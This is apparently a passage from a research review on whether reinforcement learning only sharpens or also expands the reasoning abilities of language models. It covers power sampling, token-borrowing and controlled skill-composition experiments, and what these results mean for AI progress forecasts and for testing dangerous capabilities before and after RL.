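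A single problem about wind pressure can't teach a model the geometry and number theory it needs for MATH500, so the model must have had that knowledge before RL, and training made it easier to use. This is strong evidence of latent ability on these benchmarks, but the experiment measured only single-attempt accuracy, so it can't show how far that ability extends. It also doesn't show that larger datasets never teach anything new. The 1,209 problems may have added nothing here because the base model performed so far below its ability that training on either one problem or all 1,209 mainly corrected the same faults.

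Gandhi and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2025) found that base models already sometimes backtrack from a mistaken approach and check their own work, habits often credited to RL. Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, conclude that training for reasoning mainly teaches a model when to use such habits. Better timing could raise accuracy considerably without adding a new kind of reasoning step, though a model might also combine familiar steps into solutions it would almost never have found before training.

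### Sampling likely answers without training

If RL only makes a model's likely answers more likely, a different sampling method should be able to reproduce the gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which uses neither rewards nor training. Power sampling aims to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's probability under the base model. Karan and Du set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

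Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to one complete answer with probability 0.40, and opening B leads to three, each with probability 0.20. At a temperature of 0.25, which is equivalent to a power of 4, the model weights the openings by 0.40^4 and 0.60^4 and chooses B about 84% of the time. With power sampling, the weights are 0.40^4 and 3 × 0.20^4, and the model chooses A about 84% of the time because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

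Calculating p^α for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, with a probability that depends mainly on how likely each is under the base model. After ten attempts, it adds another block. On MATH500 this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

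For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-attempt accuracy was as follows:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and did better in programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. It also beat GRPO on MATH500 whenever the models had more than one attempt, and it matched the base model's Pass@k at large k. But lowering the temperature alone produced two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500, so much of the improvement came from avoiding unlikely tokens. Contamination may also have helped, since a model assigns high probability to solutions it has memorized.

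Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these methods sample in proportion to p^α. They found that Karan and Du's program mostly accepts whichever version is likelier and gets stuck on it, and that a faster successor has a similar problem. With Qwen2.5-7B, the successor scored 70.6% on MATH500, while a much simpler search, which runs 16 samples side by side and repeatedly copies the four likeliest, scored 70.0%.

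Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match p^α directly. This made the base version of Qwen2.5-7B give uselessly short answers, because short texts tend to have higher total probabilities. The instruction-tuned version scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, and a milder α of 1.5 even raised its Pass@k at large k. Favoring likely answers can help a model solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts, but the benefit varies by model, and the earlier methods' gains did not come from sampling faithfully from p^α.

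### Borrowing the RL model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the trained model with the base model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised Pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Power sampling scored 9.6% in 2024 and 13.8% in 2025, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for greedy decoding and about 23% in both years for the RL model. It did poorly partly because it nearly doubled the share of responses that ended in repetition or never reached a final answer. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the RL gain, although the baseline already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6.

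Zhang and colleagues then generated solutions with the base model, taking occasional tokens from the RL model. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If they matched, it sampled from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the RL model's most likely token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the RL gain.

| Method (120 AIME problems) | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
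|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, base model's own favorite token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's favorite token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The RL model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and the first word alone seems to account for about a third of the gain. That estimate is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The later replacements had a larger effect, adding 5.2 points to the result with the same opening.

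Those replacements were seldom obvious signs of reflection. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary content words, and only about 2% involved openings or pause words. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but using simple rules to force the base model to write it lowered accuracy. This result fits the idea that RL teaches a model when to check its work, but the experiment tested only fixed rules for inserting such words.

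Borrowing tokens also improved coverage. With 256 attempts, the mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Choosing at random between complete answers from the two models, in a proportion that gave the same Pass@1, solved only 61.5%. So the RL model had learned choices that help on more problems than it could solve by itself, probably because the base model writes more varied solutions in which those choices can be used.

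These results count against the view that RL only pushes a model toward answers it already finds likely. At every disagreement, the base model preferred a different token from the one that helped, and using its own preference recovered much less of the gain. Such disagreements don't rule that view out, though, because the most likely complete answer can begin with the less likely opening, as in the example of the two openings. Power sampling's failure on AIME is more direct evidence, but that test used the method that Talwar and colleagues found doesn't reach its target.

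The experiment also doesn't show that RL taught the model new mathematics. The base model wrote 96% of the text, and with 256 attempts it solved as many problems on its own as the RL model did. If RL only made the base model's rare correct solutions common, that would still count as sharpening. But the RL model's 4% of a typical answer is about 250 tokens, enough to supply some mathematical steps as well as better choices among the base model's approaches.

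## Experiments with a known training history, and their bearing on forecasts and safety

When a model trained on web text shows a new behavior after RL, researchers usually can't tell whether RL created it. The pretraining data may have contained the method, and the starting model might use it so rarely that it doesn't appear even in thousands of samples. Several teams have therefore run RL on models or tasks whose relevant training history they controlled.

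### Problems just beyond the pretrained range

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, and problems with more arithmetic operations are harder. Pretraining used problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran GRPO separately on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final number were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

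| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of RL on Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | solves nearly all | no gain from any RL range |
| 11–14 operations | solves some | gain from RL on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | solves almost none | gain from RL on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain was 42 points. On the familiar problems, RL raised only single-attempt accuracy. RL was productive on problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves over many, which Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the model's "edge of competence". On much harder problems, GRPO seldom has a correct answer to learn from.

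They argue that this reconciles Yue and colleagues' results, which came from well-covered mathematics and programming, with ProRL's gains on unfamiliar puzzles. The experiments allowed only 128 attempts per problem, though, and more attempts might have closed part of the gap. But the base model had never seen a solution with more than 10 operations, so it can't have memorized the longer ones.

A second experiment used problems in two settings. Pretraining included problems with 2 to 20 operations in the first setting, but only two-operation problems in the second. RL then used both settings equally, with problems of all lengths. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to apply the longer reasoning there after RL. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

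Ordinary next-token training also helped extend the range of problems the model could solve. When part of a fixed compute budget went to next-token training on 11–14-operation problems before RL, the model scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest group than with RL alone.

### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for instance by removing vowels or adjacent duplicate letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does. The second stage gave it only the names and required it to predict the output of one function or of several nested inside each other. The test used functions left out of this second stage.

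| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90% but barely helped the model combine them. The supervised version, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems. That model never learned to combine functions reliably, so the difference came from both RL and the choice of problems.

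Yuan and colleagues also found that on five-function problems, the RL model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. They take this as clear evidence of a new skill. The result doesn't establish that, because sharpening a rare solution can have the same effect. If RL raises a success rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the lead is about 0.1 points with one attempt and 54 points with 1,024.

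The change in the model's mistakes is better evidence. On three-function problems, the starting model's most common error was to ignore the nesting, for example by analyzing only one function. After RL on two-function problems, that error disappeared, and the main remaining error was misapplying a single function.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After supervised training on basic Countdown problems, a model solved about 17% of three-number problems. RL on the string functions, including pairs of them, raised this to 35%, although the RL included no Countdown problems. Without the basic Countdown training, the same RL didn't help.

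Other experiments also found that practicing separate skills is rarely enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on isolated mathematical skills strongly improved those skills, but the gains didn't reliably extend to problems requiring two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

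Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less favorable result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic on relabeled numbers. RL improved the model's performance on chains of three to five parts only if the earlier supervised training had included two-part examples, even though the model already knew the separate skills. One possible reason is that this RL stage started with chains of three to five parts, which the model may almost never have solved, whereas Yuan and colleagues started with pairs.

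In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment, one model had learned to work both forward from the start of a calculation and backward from its result, but chose between the two methods at random. RL taught it which method suited each type of problem, and its accuracy on long problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models that had learned only one method reached 51% and 58%. The researchers saw no new method emerge during RL, although RL on harder problems made the backward method much more reliable on problems that suited it.

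### Watching new strategies form

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could check every step their model took. They invented a set of rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and pretrained a small model from scratch on chains of single rewrites. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single rewrites than fit within that limit. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so the model could have earned it with invalid steps.

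The base model solved 62.5% of the easiest group of problems within 1,024 attempts but none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model solved problems in those two groups within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single steps and then began to merge them. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a", combining the two rules above. Merged steps had overtaken single steps by about the 12,500th training iteration, and by the end most merged steps were ones the model had used before.

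Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how GRPO treats a recurring feature of the answers, such as a particular shortcut. The push toward the feature is proportional to

(share of correct answers with the feature) − (share of wrong answers with the feature).

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of four correct answers and three of four wrong ones, GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it is 50 percentage points less common in the correct answers. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains the model to copy the correct ones, including the one that uses the shortcut.

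The merged steps emerged reliably only if pretraining contained runs of consecutive reductions. When the team broke up the runs but kept the overall share of reductions about the same, far fewer merged steps appeared.

They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Supervised training first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. This starting model rarely solved problems that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with only 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four increasingly hard groups of 40. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither training stage had demonstrated or required.

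This is strong evidence that RL can assemble procedures that a starting model practically never uses. The token limit may exaggerate the expansion, because with more tokens the base model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data also probably included text about logic, so only the rewriting experiment fully controls the model's prior training data.

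### Learning hard problems and forgetting easy ones

These experiments still have to be reconciled with the shrinking coverage that Yue and colleagues found. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute it to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They pretrained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Training on the common digits lowered coverage, while training on the rare ones raised it at first and then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. Coverage did not shrink in a network that started RL without pretraining.

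They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems of different difficulty, leaving out those that remained unsolved after an initial RL run. Pass@128 after 512 steps was as follows:

| RL training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

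Training on hard problems clearly did less damage than training on the full set, which fits Chen and colleagues' overtraining analysis. The gains over the starting model are too small to prove that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. On MATH-500, the difference is one problem. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, Pass@128 fell overall but kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved. The starting model would have solved some of those problems if retested, but luck alone wouldn't make the number solved grow steadily with training.

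They also approximated each RL model by assuming that its outputs change linearly as its weights move away from their starting values. The approximation was very close for the RL models but poor for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that RL mostly reuses the features a model already has. RL could still add ability, since a model can combine old features into solutions it almost never produced before.

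### Does combining known skills count as new?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. By that definition, RL clearly taught their model a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify the same kind of gain as improving an existing strategy. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a new skill, though the two teams also disagree about some results. Most mathematical proofs also combine known steps, and few people would deny that a mathematician who finds one has shown a new ability.

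If ability is measured by what a model can solve in a given large number of attempts, combining skills counts as expansion when the starting model fails within that number. The controlled experiments show that this happens when the model has the basic skills and the RL problems are hard enough to require combining them but easy enough to earn some reward.

These experiments can't show how often large models meet those conditions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning has no neat list of basic skills, and nobody can measure how much of each skill a web-trained model has seen. The 1% threshold comes from one small model and one kind of problem. A larger model might need much less exposure, or might already have seen so many combinations that RL has little left to add.

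### Forecasts of AI progress

If RL only sharpened existing abilities, its gains would run out once a model reliably solved everything it could previously solve in many attempts. Forecasts that count on RL for rapid progress would be too optimistic. For long tasks, however, that limit could be very high. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so no realistic test would count the task as solvable. If RL sharpens each step to a 95% success rate, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. Sharpening still wouldn't make a task solvable if it needs a step the model practically never takes.

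Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, makes a cautious forecast on other grounds, namely the cost of scaling RL. Using OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimates that raising accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80% takes 100 times more computing power at the time of answering, or about 10,000 times more in RL training. Companies could afford such increases in RL training because they had started with very little. Once RL uses as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling", and concluded that advanced AI would take longer to arrive.

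Ord doesn't use the Pass@k results, so connecting them to this forecast is an inference. Sharpening could help explain the slow returns, since the problems left unsolved would be those on which a model rarely earns a reward. But returns would also be slow if RL kept adding new abilities but required a lot of compute to do so.

AlphaZero is a common counterexample to the claim that RL can't create ability. Yuan and colleagues point out that it learned Go from scratch and went on to beat human experts. Ord also accepts that RL has taken other systems beyond human level. AlphaZero proves that RL can create ability, but it always had something to learn from, because one side wins each game of Go even when a beginner plays against itself. A language model that never produces a correct proof gets no such signal.

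Evidence from leading models is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. This counts against the idea that RL contributes little, but it doesn't show whether RL sharpened existing abilities or added new ones. Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' gains to longer reasoning, which RL had made useful.

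AI systems also solved several famous open problems in 2026. Whatever limits RL has, they didn't prevent those results. But a proof shows what the finished system can do, and that ability may come from pretraining, RL, long reasoning or many attempts. To learn what RL contributed, researchers would have to give the pre-RL model the same problems and resources.

### Safety tests and capability limits

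The sharpening results also suggest a way to look for dangerous abilities before RL makes them reliable, although none of the studies above tests it. Suppose a starting model completes a harmful task in 0.1% of attempts. A test with 10 attempts has a 1% chance of producing at least one success, while one with 3,000 has a 95% chance. Developers could therefore sample a starting model thousands of times and treat even rare successes as a warning. This would be expensive for tasks that a program can't grade.

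A clean result before RL would offer limited reassurance. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' hardest groups, 1,024 attempts per problem gave no sign of what the model would do after RL. Testers would also need to check whether the model has the component skills, and repeat the tests during and after RL. Testing only the finished model would not be enough either, because RL can make a solution rare without removing the underlying skill, and later training might bring the solution back.

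In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the shared measure of capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up.

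Whether RL only sharpens a model may affect whether a limit on perplexity would work, though this is again an inference. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which pretraining directly improves. If RL could only make a starting model's solutions more reliable, limiting that model's perplexity might indirectly limit what RL could achieve. If RL builds new procedures, as in the rewriting experiment, two models with the same perplexity could end up with very different abilities. Sharpening alone could also make such a limit ineffective, because it can take a model from almost never completing a 20-step task to completing it a third of the time, perhaps with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text.
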